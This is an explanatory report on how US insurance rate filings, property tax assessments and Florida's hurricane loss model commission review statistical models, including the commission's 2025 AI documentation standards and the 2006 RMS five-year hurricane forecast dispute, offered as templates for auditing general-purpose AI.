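# Insurance rate filing and property assessment model review as templates for auditing AI

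## How insurance rates and property tax values are set and checked

Most American homeowners pay insurance premiums and property taxes that are based on statistical models, and a government body has some duty to check each model. Private insurers set the premiums, and in most states they must justify them to the state's insurance regulator in documents known as a rate filing. Local governments charge property tax as a share of each property's value. An official called an assessor estimates that value for every property in a county or town, usually with a model fitted to recent sales, and state agencies check the results.

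States have reviewed insurance rates and property assessments in some form for decades, so these reviews are an obvious source of ideas for auditing a newer kind of model, general-purpose AI. These models, such as large language models, can do many kinds of task, and companies build them into many products.

### Why states regulate insurance prices

In 1869, the US Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* that insurance was not interstate commerce, which left its regulation to the states. The Court reversed that view in 1944. State regulators write shared guidance through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has no regulatory power. After the 1944 ruling, the NAIC proposed the bill that became the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 (NAIC, *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, 2024). The Act kept regulation with the states and exempted insurers from much of federal antitrust law,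 but only to the extent that state law regulates them.

That condition matters because insurers pool their claims records. A small company has too few claims to estimate its costs well, so advisory organizations collect loss data from many insurers and publish the results. Without state supervision, competitors who shared cost data this way would be breaking antitrust law. Insurers therefore accept price review partly in return for an antitrust exemption. According to the NAIC, the states used this opportunity to impose stronger price rules than insurers would otherwise have accepted.

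*Insurance — Rate Regulation*, in the Wisconsin Statutes, lists among its purposes protecting the public from bad rates, encouraging price competition as the best way to get good ones, keeping formal controls in reserve in case competition fails, and preventing federal antitrust law from applying to insurance.

### The parts of a price and the three legal tests

An insurer bases its price on the loss cost, which is the expected insured loss per unit of coverage, such as one car for one year. If 6 in every 100 cars have a claim in a year and the average claim costs $7,000, the loss cost is 0.06 × $7,000 = $420. The price must also cover expenses, such as paying agents and staff, and leave a profit. If expenses take 25% of each premium and profit takes 5%, the remaining 70% must cover claims, so the price is $420 ÷ 0.70 = $600. Of that, $420 goes to claims, $150 to expenses and $30 to profit.

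The ratio of price to loss cost, here about 1.43, is the loss cost multiplier. An insurer can take the $420 loss cost from an advisory organization and supply only the multiplier, as the NAIC explains in *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020). In a real filing, the insurer starts with several past years of premiums and claims and adjusts them for rising costs, catastrophes and the expected growth of claims before they close. It then divides the overall rate change among groups of customers.

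State laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under Colorado Revised Statutes' *Standards for rates*, a rate is excessive if it would probably earn the insurer an unreasonably large long-run profit for the coverage provided, or if the insurer's expenses are unreasonably large relative to the service customers get. A price of $840 on the car above, with claims and expenses unchanged, would leave $270 of profit and would probably be excessive.

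A rate is inadequate if it clearly cannot sustain projected losses and expenses, or if its continued use would tend to create a monopoly. At $500, the insurer would be $70 short on each car. Inadequate rates are banned because an insurer that undercharges for long enough may run out of money to pay claims.

Insurance rates are unfairly discriminatory if, after allowing for practical limitations, price differences fail to equitably reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. For example, two drivers who are each expected to cost the insurer $420 in claims and $150 in expenses should pay about the same. Charging one $600 and the other $700 would be unfair discrimination unless practical limitations explained the difference.

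This third test is whether a price follows cost, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the phrase. A characteristic that predicts claims will generally pass, however unjust it seems to the person paying, unless some other law forbids it. For example, Hancock (2026), in *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes*, reports that a leading backer of Illinois's new auto insurance law had attacked insurers for pricing on credit scores and ZIP codes. The final text bans unfairly discriminatory rates but does not specifically prohibit either practice.

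The excessiveness test is loose in a different way, because it depends so heavily on the word "unreasonably". Wisconsin avoids this problem by presuming that rates are not excessive wherever a reasonable degree of price competition exists. The commissioner then looks at the number of insurers, the spread of their prices and their long-run profits, and so reviews the market but barely examines any insurer's model.

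States also have different rules on which losses can support a rate. Colorado insurers must rely on losses within the state unless these are too few to support a rate, and must disclose what other loss experience they used. In Florida, the regulator considers losses both inside and outside the state (*Fla. Stat. 627.062*).

### Prior approval, file and use, and the rest

The effect of these three tests depends on when the regulator applies them. NAIC staff sort the states' rules in *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers’ Compensation, Title* (2025). Under prior approval, an insurer may not use a rate until the regulator approves it. Under file and use, the insurer files first and may then charge the rate, though the regulator can disapprove it later. Under use and file, the insurer may charge the rate first, and the filing is due some days later. In a few markets, insurers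 file nothing but must keep records and produce them on request. Under flex rating, only changes beyond a set percentage need approval.

Many prior approval laws contain a "deemer", a clause that approves a filing if the regulator does not respond by a deadline. In Pennsylvania, for example, most property and casualty filings other than workers' compensation count as approved after 30 days unless the regulator extends the period or objects. An actuary may therefore have examined an approved model in detail, or nobody may have reviewed it before the deadline.

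Rate filing rules differ both between and within states. California requires prior approval for car and home insurance rates. Florida lets home insurers file rates either 90 days before using them or within 30 days after. Alabama requires approval for personal insurance rates but lets insurers use most commercial rates as soon as they file them, unless the increase is 10% or more.

Illinois shows that a state can require insurers to file their rates without controlling them. The NAIC listed it in 2025 as a use-and-file state, where home and car insurers file within 10 days of using a rate. Yet according to Hancock, Illinois and Wyoming were the only states that exercised no regulatory control over rates. After State Farm raised its Illinois homeowners' rates by an average of 27.2%, the legislature passed two laws that take effect in July 2027. Under these laws, insurers may still charge a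 new rate once they file it, but the department can review it and order refunds of any excess. The department has 60 days from the filing to notify the insurer (Amacher, 2026, *Pritzker Signs Bills Giving Insurance Department Power to Overturn Rate Changes*).

Industry groups said that Illinois was moving toward the rigid system of "struggling insurance markets like California". That seems exaggerated, since insurers have to wait for approval in California but will not in Illinois. Their worry about having to refund money months later is more plausible. Other state politicians want looser rules. In July 2026 the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL, 2026) re-adopted a model bill that would put personal insurance on use and file and drop filing for commercial insurance.

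### What the three kinds of model take in and give out

A pricing model takes in an insurer's past policies, with the characteristics of each customer and the claims that followed, and gives out a factor for each characteristic. The standard form is the generalized linear model, or GLM. In the version insurers commonly use for prices, the logarithm of the expected loss is a sum,

log(expected loss) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

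where each x is a characteristic and each b is a number that the software fits to the data. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product: a base amount multiplied by one factor per characteristic. If the base is $420, drivers under 25 carry a factor of 1.5 and cars kept in a garage carry 0.9, then a young driver with a garage has an expected loss of 420 × 1.5 × 0.9 = $567, and a price of $810 on the same 70% rule. The NAIC's 2020 paper warns that a GLM in effect treats its data as fully reliable however few records it has. A factor for a small group can therefore look as solid as any other until someone checks its margin of error. The factors an insurer finally selects may also differ from the ones the model produced.

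This approach works poorly for hurricanes and wildfires, because a house can go fifty years without a loss and then lose its roof in an afternoon. A catastrophe model uses the location, construction and coverage of each insured property to compute the insured damage from many simulated disasters. If a house suffers $100,000 of damage in one simulated year out of every 200 and none in the others, its average annual loss is $500, which goes into the loss cost. The model also estimates a probable maximum loss for all the insurer's policies together, a level that losses should exceed only rarely. Insurers use it to decide how much money and reinsurance they need.

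Mass appraisal means valuing many properties at once. The model takes in a file of recent sales and a file of every property's characteristics, and produces an estimated market value for each property as of a single date. If sales in a neighborhood imply $150 per square foot plus $20,000 for a garage, a 1,500-square-foot house with a garage is valued at $245,000, even if it hasn't sold in thirty years. Massachusetts teaches its assessors the method in a *Mass Appraisal Module* (2026), which covers both files and the statistical tests for whether the values are at the right level and fair between owners.

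### A vendor's model inside an insurer's filing

Insurers generally build or commission their own pricing models, but they often rent catastrophe models from specialist companies, so the same model can appear in many insurers' filings. The modeller, meaning the company or institution that builds the model, does not sell insurance, and the insurers that use the model may not know in detail how it works.

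In Florida, a state commission of experts decides whether a hurricane model is acceptable, and the insurance regulator then reviews each insurer's filing. Under Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*, an insurer may not modify or adjust a model that the commission has accepted. This prevents insurers from getting a sound model accepted and then tuning its output. The modeller's trade secrets stay out of public records, although the commission, the regulator and the state's consumer advocate may see them. The regulator still makes the final decision on rates, because an insurer can use bad data in a good model or add too much profit.

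States also share some of the work of reviewing models. In a draft manual, NAIC (2025) describes staff who review models at a state's request, giving priority to models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors active in ten or more states. Other participating regulators can read the reports, but the public cannot. The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, so each state still decides for itself.

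### Assessors and the agencies above them

Property tax assessors are public officials, often elected, who earn no profit from a wrong value but may have other reasons to set one. Where a state divides a tax among counties in proportion to their property values, a county that values its homes too low shifts part of its bill onto other counties. *Assuring Assessment Quality*, published by the assessors' professional body, the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), gives this as one reason for state supervision and quotes an older text on "destructively competitive underassessment".

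The Washington Department of Revenue (2023) reviews a county's procedures and issues requirements, which the county must meet to comply with state law, and recommendations, which it may ignore. Supervising agencies more often test the assessed values themselves with a ratio study, which compares them with sale prices. A house assessed at $180,000 that sells for $200,000 has a ratio of 90%. The Vermont Department of Taxes cites an IAAO standard that the median ratio should be between 90% and 110%. An assessor who overvalues cheap houses and undervalues expensive ones can still have a median ratio of 100%, so agencies also measure spread and bias.

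Compliance with IAAO standards is voluntary, according to the IAAO's *Standard on Oversight Agency Responsibilities* (2020), but many state agencies have adopted them. The New York State Department of Taxation and Finance provides for a ratio study that compares assessed values with a computer model's estimates instead of sale prices. This may be the best option when few properties sell, but it cannot catch an error that the assessed values and the model's estimates share.

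Property owners can also check assessments by appealing values they think are too high. In Wyoming, the State Board of Equalization both hears appeals and oversees assessments. Insurance customers often have less recourse. In Wisconsin, for example, courts have held that private parties cannot sue to enforce the rate standards, which leaves enforcement mainly to the insurance commissioner.

### Before use and after use

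Prior approval and Florida's acceptance of hurricane models happen before anyone pays a price based on the model. File and use is mostly a check afterward, although a waiting period lets the regulator object first. Use and file, refund orders and owners' appeals come after the rate or property value has been set, when someone is already paying based on it or is about to. Ratio studies test finished property values, but a state can run one before tax bills go out, as Ohio does.

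The longer a model's errors take to show up in real outcomes, the more an early check has to catch. Some of the houses an assessor values sell every month, and each sale tests the model without requiring access to it. Car insurance rates take longer to test because 94 of the 100 cars in the example have no claim in a given year, so only the total over thousands of policies is informative. A hurricane model can be badly wrong for decades before enough storms arrive to show it, so reviewers have to examine the science and the code.

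General-purpose AI models fit none of these cases neatly. One model serves thousands of purposes, many of them chosen by companies that did not build it, and it produces no single number that reviewers could compare with a sale price or a year's claims. The older reviews include a filing, a deadline, outside experts, a test against outcomes and a right to object. The insurance and property tax cases can help show which of these features would still work for a general-purpose model.

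## Florida's hurricane model commission, step by step

In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, Florida's Legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to examine hurricane models before insurers use them. According to Florida Statutes, home insurance rates can meet the legal tests only with reliable projections of hurricane losses, and the state needed experts to settle conflicts among actuaries over how to make them. The law also makes it state policy to encourage "the most sophisticated actuarial methods". The Legislature had thus chosen to use models and left the commission to decide which ones.

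The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology adopted its first standards in June 1996, revised them every year until 2009, and has revised them in every odd-numbered year since. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), a rulebook of almost 400 pages, contains the current set. The commission has accepted six models under the previous set, the 2023 standards. Five belong to companies (Verisk, Moody's, Cotality, Karen Clark & Company and Impact Forecasting), and the sixth is a public model from Florida International University.

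### Twelve seats and one binding rule

The law reserves each of the commission's twelve seats for a particular job or field. Five members serve because of another position they hold: the state's insurance consumer advocate, the official who runs the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, the head of Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, the director of emergency management, and the actuary on the Fund's advisory council. The Fund is a state program that reinsures home insurers. Citizens is the state-backed insurer for people who can't find private coverage. The insurance regulator appoints one of its own actuaries, and the governor appoints a structural engineer. The state's elected chief financial officer appoints the other five: an actuary from an insurer with at least 1% of the state's homeowners' premiums, and four state university professors, one each in insurance finance, statistics,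 computer system design and hurricane meteorology.

Members work without pay, and nobody can sue them over their decisions. Some have a stake in the outcome. Citizens sells home insurance, and the Fund, which pays for the commission's staff and travel, must use accepted methods in its own pricing as far as feasible. The rulebook treats such general conflicts as inherent in the expertise the commission needs. It bars members from voting only when they, their relatives, their business associates or their employers stand to gain or lose directly.

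The commission has power because insurers must use the methods it accepts in their rate filings and may not adjust them. Insurers can choose among the accepted models, however, so one that wants higher rates could pick the model that projects the highest losses for its own policies. Insurance Journal reports that a 2023 state law also lets property insurers average two or more models.

The law also limits what people can dispute later. The Legislature intended insurers to follow the commission's standards unless evidence shows that the insurer applied them wrongly, so a rate dispute is more likely to be about how the insurer used a model than about the model itself. The Legislature also exempted the standards from chapter 120, the state administrative procedure law under which people ordinarily challenge an agency's rules.

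### Six groups of standards

The 2025 rulebook contains 38 standards in six groups. The last column of this table shows whether the commission had a member with the matching expertise in August 2026.

| Group | Standards | What they cover | Matching seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Scope, staff qualifications, use of AI, editing | No specific seat |
| Meteorological | 6 | Past hurricanes, wind fields, changes in storm strength | Vacant |
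| Statistical | 6 | Fit to data, sensitivity, uncertainty, known losses | Vacant |
| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage to buildings and contents, protective features | Filled |
| Actuarial | 8 | Loss costs, deductibles, insured values | Two of three actuaries |
| Computer/information | 10 | Requirements, code, testing, security | Vacant |

One actuarial standard covers whether losses relate logically to risk. To test this, the commission gives every modeller the same imaginary houses. One is a wood-frame house from 1980 with a gable roof, small nails and no window protection. Another dates from 2007 and has a hip roof, larger nails, metal straps and protected windows. Both carry $100,000 of building coverage. If a model gave the stronger house the higher loss cost at the same location, the modeller would have to justify the result.

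Each standard comes with up to two kinds of evidence. Disclosures are questions that the modeller must answer in its written submission, which is a public record. Audit items cover material that the modeller regards as a trade secret. The modeller shows this material on site to the Professional Team, the outside experts who inspect models for the commission, and presents some of it to the commission in a closed meeting. Disclosures are not supposed to require trade secrets, so a modeller cannot respond to one simply by saying that it will show the answer to the Professional Team.

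The public can see a good deal, including a file of each model's loss costs by ZIP code and a summary of how its main parts work. Four forms are potential trade secrets, including the results for the imaginary houses and a comparison with real claims from Citizens, and each modeller decides whether to publish them. Withholding the Citizens comparison matters because actual claims are among the best evidence outsiders could use to judge a model, though the submission does contain other comparisons with past losses.

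### Notice, deficiencies and the pre-visit letter

A modeller that wanted a review under the 2025 standards had to notify the commission by Monday, November 2, 2026, because the original deadline of November 1 fell on a Sunday. Outsiders can't easily learn who met the deadline. The commission posts a modeller's final submission once it has accepted the model, but anyone who wants the original version must file a public records request. The six modellers with a current acceptance have the most reason to apply, since their acceptances normally expire in 2027, four years after the year of the standards they met.

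Along with its notice, the modeller sends a submission that responds to every standard and disclosure. The modeller must explain how the model complies, not just repeat the standard's wording. The Professional Team reads the submissions and reports its findings to the commission, which is due to meet in January 2027 to consider them.

The commission separates deficiencies from issues. A deficiency is missing or unclear documentation, such as an unanswered question or an omitted scientific reference. The modeller must correct it in writing by a deadline. Otherwise, the review ends and the modeller cannot resubmit until after the next revision of the standards. An issue is a doubt about how the model works or whether its theory is sound. The modeller answers it during the site visit and again at the final meeting.

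The commission cannot make one modeller publish its answer to an issue, because competitors would learn more about that company than it learned about them. If the commission thinks the public needs the answer, it must add the question to the disclosures that every modeller completes. This is a sensible way to treat rivals fairly, although the public may have to wait for the next revision.

Before the visit, the Professional Team sends a letter with questions specific to that submission. The modeller gets at least two months' notice of the date and can ask for one conference call to clarify what the team wants.

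### The site visit

In November 2025 the Professional Team had eleven members: three meteorologists and two specialists each in statistics, actuarial science, building damage and computing. They work under contract to the State Board of Administration, which houses the commission. Site visits for this cycle run from January to April 2027.

As well as reading documents, the team has the modeller run the model live under its supervision. According to the commission's rulebook, this is meant to prevent modellers from recalibrating a model just to produce desirable results. The team can also inspect the data and code. The modeller must show the team all insurance claims data it has received or processed since its last submission and explain any changes it made to the data. If the commission has accepted the model before, the team concentrates on what has changed but also examines selected parts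 that have not.

A new standard in 2025 requires a "code dive", a walkthrough of one feature of the model from beginning to end. If a modeller has changed how fast its simulated hurricanes weaken over land, for example, the reviewers start with the written requirement for the change, find the component in the model's design, read the code that implements it, look at the tests, and finish with the revision history. At least some of the tests must come from people other than the original programmers. The modeller prepares code dives in advance for specified kinds of changes, and the reviewers can ask for others during the visit. The unplanned ones are probably more revealing, because the modeller can't rehearse them.

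The submission must also include seven signed certification forms, one for each of the six groups of standards and one for editing. On each standards form, a qualified person certifies that the model meets that group's standards, that the related disclosures are accurate, unbiased and complete, and that nobody has influenced the signer's opinion. The signer for building damage must be an engineer with a Florida license and must write the license number on the form. Every change to the model or the submission requires new signatures. The signers may be the modeller's own employees, which limits their independence, but a licensed engineer or credentialed actuary who signs a false statement risks their career.

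If the team concludes that the model fails a standard, it may not tell the modeller how to fix the problem and may only respond to corrections the modeller proposes. This rule probably keeps reviewers from judging their own fixes. It probably also protects trade secrets, because the same reviewers see the secrets of competing modellers and could reveal them through their advice.

The modeller can fix a fault while the team is still there. Otherwise it has seven days to ask for another visit and then up to sixty days to send revised documents. If it disagrees with the team, it can argue its case before the commission or withdraw. RMS, now Moody's, withdrew in a dispute over its five-year hurricane forecast.

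### Sealed envelopes and a closed meeting

On the last day of the visit, the team gives the modeller a draft of its report, and the modeller may remove anything it considers a trade secret. If the team disagrees that a passage is secret, the removed text goes into an envelope, and the team leader signs across the seal and adds the date and time. Staff keep the envelope in a secure place, open it at the commission's closed meeting, reseal it afterward, and eventually destroy it under the state's records schedule.

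A modeller's secrecy claim can therefore always keep a disputed passage from the public, but never from the commission. The rule settles the dispute without a judge or a delay. Its weakness is that nobody independent decides whether the passage deserved protection, so a modeller loses nothing by claiming too much secrecy.

The closed meeting follows the modeller's opening presentation at the public meeting. Only commission members, staff, the Professional Team and the modeller's people may attend, and they may discuss only trade secrets. Staff remove all phones and laptops except those needed for the meeting. The modeller hands out numbered copies of its slides and collects them, along with everyone's notes, before anyone leaves. State law requires a recording of the whole session, and the recording is exempt from public records requests. The commission may not vote in the closed meeting.

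These sessions exist because modellers had refused to reveal secrets at public meetings where competitors could listen. Modellers must still leave out anything that a contract with a third party forbids them to disclose, so a component licensed from another company could be harder to examine than one the modeller built.

### The vote, the letter and the appeal

The commission then returns to public session and goes through the standards in order. The modeller must explain with evidence how the model meets each one, and the Professional Team comments. Members vote by roll call and may abstain only if they have a direct conflict of interest.

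The commission must hold at least one vote for each of the six groups of standards, and a favorable vote counts as a finding that the model meets every standard in the group. Any member can ask for a separate vote on a particular standard. A model that fails to get a majority on even one standard is not accepted, so excellent meteorology cannot make up for a weak damage component.

The commission plans to hold these meetings between May and July 2027. A successful modeller then gets a letter that names the exact version of the model, the software platform and the settings that insurers may use in Florida, and a copy goes to the insurance regulator. The acceptance lasts until November 1, 2029, and insurers may use the model in filings for another 120 days, until March 1, 2030.

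A modeller whose model is rejected has thirty days to appeal to the commission itself, which must hold a public meeting on the appeal within sixty days. Members first vote on whether to reconsider. If they agree to, they vote separately on each disputed standard, based on new evidence. A second rejection is final for that cycle.

Only the modeller has this right. Homeowners can attend the public meetings, and anyone can propose changes to the standards by submitting exact wording at least ten business days ahead, although the chair can decline to take up the proposal. Outsiders cannot appeal an acceptance. In California, outside groups can take part in the review of wildfire models, whereas in Florida consumers are represented mainly by the insurance consumer advocate, who has one vote and full access to the modellers' trade secrets.

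### When an accepted model changes

Software changes between reviews and errors turn up, so the commission requires a modeller to report without delay any difference between the model it accepted and the one clients are using. The notice must state when and how the modeller found the difference, what caused it, and how the modeller will prevent another. The chair and at least three members of the Professional Team check the effect and classify the difference by size.

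Suppose the accepted model gives one ZIP code a loss cost of $4.00 per $1,000 of coverage, or $1,200 a year for a house insured for $300,000.

- **Type I:** The model differs in some way, but no ZIP code's loss cost changes, and neither does any probable maximum loss. The modeller only has to document the difference.
- **Type II:** Some loss costs change, but none by more than 1%. A move from $4.00 to $4.03 is a change of 0.75%, which adds $9 a year for this house. The modeller has fourteen days to correct the model, and the commission reviews the correction at a meeting. If the modeller misses the deadline, it loses its acceptance until the commission approves a revised model.
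- **Type III:** At least one loss cost changes by more than 1%. A move from $4.00 to $4.06 is a change of 1.5%, or $18 a year for this house. The commission suspends its acceptance as soon as it receives the notice. If the modeller does not correct the model within sixty days, the commission withdraws the acceptance, subject to appeal.

Probable maximum losses have their own threshold, the third significant digit. If a model's estimate moves from $48.21 billion to $48.24 billion, both figures round to $48.2 billion and the difference is Type II. If it moves to $48.26 billion instead, the new figure rounds to $48.3 billion and the difference is Type III.

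This is a strict test of whether a model has stayed the same, and it works because anyone with the model can recompute its numerical outputs. Modellers must state whether two runs with identical inputs, code and random seeds give identical results. The system's weakness is that it relies on modellers to report themselves, even though an honest report of a large error brings an immediate suspension. The Professional Team partly checks this self-reporting at its next visit, when it reviews the past five years of version history.

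The commission has a simpler process for routine updates. A modeller that changes only its software platform can keep using the model for up to sixty days while the commission considers a signed certification that the change does not affect Florida results. On June 20, 2025, Moody's asked the commission to approve its hurricane model on a newer version of its platform, and the commission's reply (2025) came six days later. In a letter under the 2021 standards (2025), the commission found an earlier Moody's model "functionally equivalent" on versions 2.27.0 and 2.28.1 of the same platform. Requiring a full review each time would give modellers a reason to put off ordinary maintenance.

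### The 2025 standards on AI

On October 28, 2025, the commission adopted its first two standards on artificial intelligence. It defines AI as machine learning models "for processing and generating text, code, data, images, audio, or video". This definition clearly covers a coding assistant, but it may not cover a small statistical model that predicts roof damage from wind speed.

Standard G-3 deals with AI in the hurricane model itself. The modeller must have a written policy on AI as it relates to projecting losses. It must document whether its AI models are in-house, proprietary or open source, and what it uses them for. It must also document how it collected the data, trained and ran the models, and measured how well they worked.

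Standard CI-2 covers AI that helps write and test the software. The modeller's guidelines must set out which uses it allows and prohibits, how it checks for wrong output, who is responsible, how it protects data, and how staff report malfunctions or misuse. Staff must have training on the policy, and the modeller must review it regularly.

Neither standard bans any use of AI or sets a performance level, so a modeller with a permissive policy could comply as easily as one with a strict policy. But a component built with AI still has to pass the other 36 standards, including the tests against past losses, and a reviewer can trace AI-written code in a code dive like any other code. Requiring documentation and then testing the results seems a reasonable first step for a model with such a narrow purpose.

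The secrecy rules are odder. CI-2 includes a public disclosure on how AI assists with software engineering, but G-3 has only audit items, so the details of AI that shapes wind or damage estimates can stay on site and in the closed meeting.

CI-2 may also be difficult to apply to commercial tools. The Professional Team will review the training data and learning algorithms of the AI that modellers use in software engineering. A modeller can provide these for a system it trained itself, but it probably has no access to the training data of another company's large language model. The first reviews under this standard, in early 2027, will show how the team handles this.

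### What "accurate" means

The law requires the commission to find whether models are "accurate or reliable" but does not define either word, so the commission wrote its own definitions. A model is accurate if it meets the commission's standards, and reliable if repeated use gives statistically similar results without inherent or known bias. According to the rulebook, accuracy cannot necessarily mean that a model "conforms exactly to known facts", given the nature of the modelling.

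This looks circular. In its letter, the commission tells a modeller that the model complies with the standards and is also "sufficiently accurate and reliable", but under the commission's definition the second claim adds nothing to the first.

The commission has a decent defense, because nobody can observe the true average annual loss for a house and any finding of accuracy has to rest on indirect evidence. The standards call for a good deal of that evidence, including fit to historical data, replication of known hurricane losses, and analysis of how uncertain inputs affect the results. A model that meets the standards has passed some tests that it could have failed.

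The commission's definition of accuracy cannot be used to choose between models that disagree. The commission reviews each model independently of the others. Suppose one accepted model gives a ZIP code a loss cost of $4.00 and another gives it $5.00. Both are accurate in the commission's sense, although a homeowner would pay quite different prices under them. If the first model's figure changed to $4.06, however, the commission would suspend that model. People who read "accurate" in an acceptance letter could easily miss that the process is much better at detecting changes in a model than at establishing which model is closest to the truth.

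### Five empty seats

Because the definition depends on the standards, the people who write and apply them matter a great deal. The November 2025 rulebook lists five of the commission's twelve seats as vacant. These are the five that the chief financial officer fills: the insurer's actuary and the professors of insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and meteorology. *Commission Members* (2025), a list from January 2025, shows at least three of these seats filled. All five were empty by May, according to the commission's next list (2025), and they were still vacant on August 25, 2026, according to a more recent one (2026).

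Because of the vacancies, the commission has exactly seven members, the number it needs for a quorum. A single absence would prevent any official vote, although members can take part by phone and the directors of Citizens and emergency management can name substitutes. With all seven present, four votes are enough to accept a model.

The second effect is on expertise. Of the 38 standards, 22 are in the meteorological, statistical and computer groups, and the commission's seats for those three fields are all vacant. It apparently had no computer expert among its members when it adopted its AI standards. The Professional Team partly makes up for this, as it has specialists in all three fields, helps draft the standards and comments on each one before the vote. But the rulebook allows the team only to verify information and make observations, while the commission judges whether a model is appropriate.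 Without colleagues who can question the team's meteorology or statistics, the remaining members may have little choice but to follow the team.

The vacancies partly result from the law, under which the five appointees serve only until the end of the term of the chief financial officer who chose them. A change of officer can therefore empty all five seats at once. The law firm Colodny Fass reported in *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Meeting Canceled* (2011) that the commission called off a meeting in January 2011 because the newly elected officer, Jeff Atwater, had not yet made the five appointments. The next four-year term begins in January 2027, when the commission is due to start reviewing the new submissions.

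## The five-year hurricane forecast of 2006

In 2007 the commission's review kept a five-year hurricane forecast out of Florida's home insurance prices. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a modeller now owned by Moody's, had used the forecast in place of the average number of past hurricanes, and the change raised its estimate of Florida's average annual losses by about 40%.

Every hurricane model includes an assumption about how many hurricanes will reach land each year. Modellers had usually taken the average since about 1900, which is roughly 1.7 US landfalls a year. About 0.7 of those are major hurricanes, with winds of at least 111 miles per hour, which cause most of the damage. But hurricanes come in busy and quiet periods. In *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (2007), Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood of RMS counted an average of 1.2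 landfalls a year from 1970 to 1994 and 2.2 over the following twelve years.

After the 2004 and 2005 seasons caused more than $80 billion of insured losses, RMS argued that the long-run average would understate the risk for some years to come. It chose a five-year forecast partly because El Niño, a Pacific warming that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, roughly averages out over that time. Another reason was that most insurance business decisions have a horizon of five years or less.

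### Four scientists in Bermuda

In October 2005, RMS invited four hurricane researchers, Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders, to a meeting in Bermuda. RMS gave them storm statistics and a facilitator but did not tell them how their answers would translate into money. Each expert gave the probability that the true landfall rate would exceed certain values, such as the long-run average and the higher average since 1995. RMS turned these probabilities into a landfall rate for each expert and averaged the results.

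The forecast was about 2.1 hurricane landfalls a year, including 0.9 by major hurricanes. That was 35% more major hurricanes and 20% more weaker ones than the long-run average.

RMS checked the figure for major hurricanes a second way. The panel expected 3.9 a year in the whole Atlantic, and since 1950 about 27% of such storms had reached the US coast at that strength, which gives 3.9 × 0.27, or about one a year. This was weak confirmation, because the share reaching the coast varies so much. From 1995 to 2003 it was only about 10%, which would have given 0.39 a year, well below the long-run average.

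In March 2006 RMS announced that modelled losses would rise by an average of 40% across Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% farther north, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006). A 40% increase would raise a house's expected hurricane loss from $1,200 to $1,680 a year.

RMS said the four experts had agreed unanimously that the rate should be above the long-run average. Two of them later described a less orderly process to St. John (2010) for a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation, which Pielke (2010) quotes at length. "We were just winging it," Elsner said. He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested a shift north toward the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. Emanuel said that if he had known in 2005 what he knew later,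 he would have been even more skeptical.

These are memories from years later, but RMS's own paper supports Elsner on the main point. Lonfat and colleagues write that the meeting had time to settle only overall activity and left the regional split to later research. RMS then put some of the largest increases on Florida's east coast, so the 40% figure for Florida depended on a step that the panel never debated.

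### Why RMS withdrew its model

RMS was the first company to submit a forecast of this kind to the commission. In May 2007 the Professional Team told RMS that version 6.0 of its model would not meet the standards, and RMS withdrew it to make changes. Colodny Fass reported that the commission accepted models from three rivals the same week.

According to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), the Professional Team found that the standards did not allow the five-year rate. RMS resubmitted the model with a straight average of hurricanes since 1900, and that version passed every standard in June. The team also had doubts about how RMS had produced the forecast. According to *Hazardous simulations*, Gray's (2021) history of the dispute, one reviewer told the press that RMS could not satisfactorily answer some questions, especially about its reliance on a small group of experts.

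The commission could therefore exclude the forecast without deciding whether it was right. Anyone can check an average of past storms, and a modeller has little room to bias it. But if hurricanes are becoming more frequent or more intense, the rule makes every accepted model wrong in the same direction. PropertyCasualty360 reported that RMS complained of a "disconnect between the current regulatory standards and science" and promised to work for new standards.

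The commission heard RMS's case for a shorter baseline in August 2007. In September it rejected nearly all the changes to the standards that private modellers had proposed, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007). In November it discussed a draft position statement on changing hurricane risk, written by its own meteorologist, Hugh Willoughby. By mid-2009 it had still not accepted a near-term forecast from any company.

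### Five years without a major landfall

No major hurricane reached the US coast between 2006 and 2010. RMS's forecast rate of 0.9 a year implied four or five, and the long-run average implied about three. Clark (2009) had already compared the forecasts with the first three seasons. Karen Clark had founded AIR, one of RMS's main competitors, but she criticized AIR's forecast as well.

| 2006–2008 | Long-run average | RMS forecast | Actual |
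|---|---|---|---|
| US hurricane landfalls | 5.1 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured losses | $30 billion | $42 billion | $13.3 billion |

Clark had to estimate the landfall forecast from RMS's increase in losses, and this method probably overstates it. The rate in RMS's paper gives 6.3 landfalls over three years, which is still well above the actual number.

Five years without a major landfall are weaker evidence than they look. The RMS panel assumed that landfalls follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. At a rate of 0.9 a year, the chance of no major landfall in five years is about 1.1%. At the long-run rate of 0.66, it is about 3.7%. The result was about three times as likely at the long-run rate, but unlikely at both.

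By the same arithmetic, a test of the old rate, 0.66, against the higher rate, 0.9, would need roughly 80 years of landfalls to wrongly reject the old rate only 5% of the time and detect the higher rate 80% of the time. The true rate would also have to stay constant throughout. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who took part in RMS's 2008 panel, made a similar argument in a 2009 paper. With so many predictions available, he wrote, some will beat the historical average, but for decades nobody will know whether that was skill or luck. He recommended using the average as a baseline and labelling any departure from it as a hedge.

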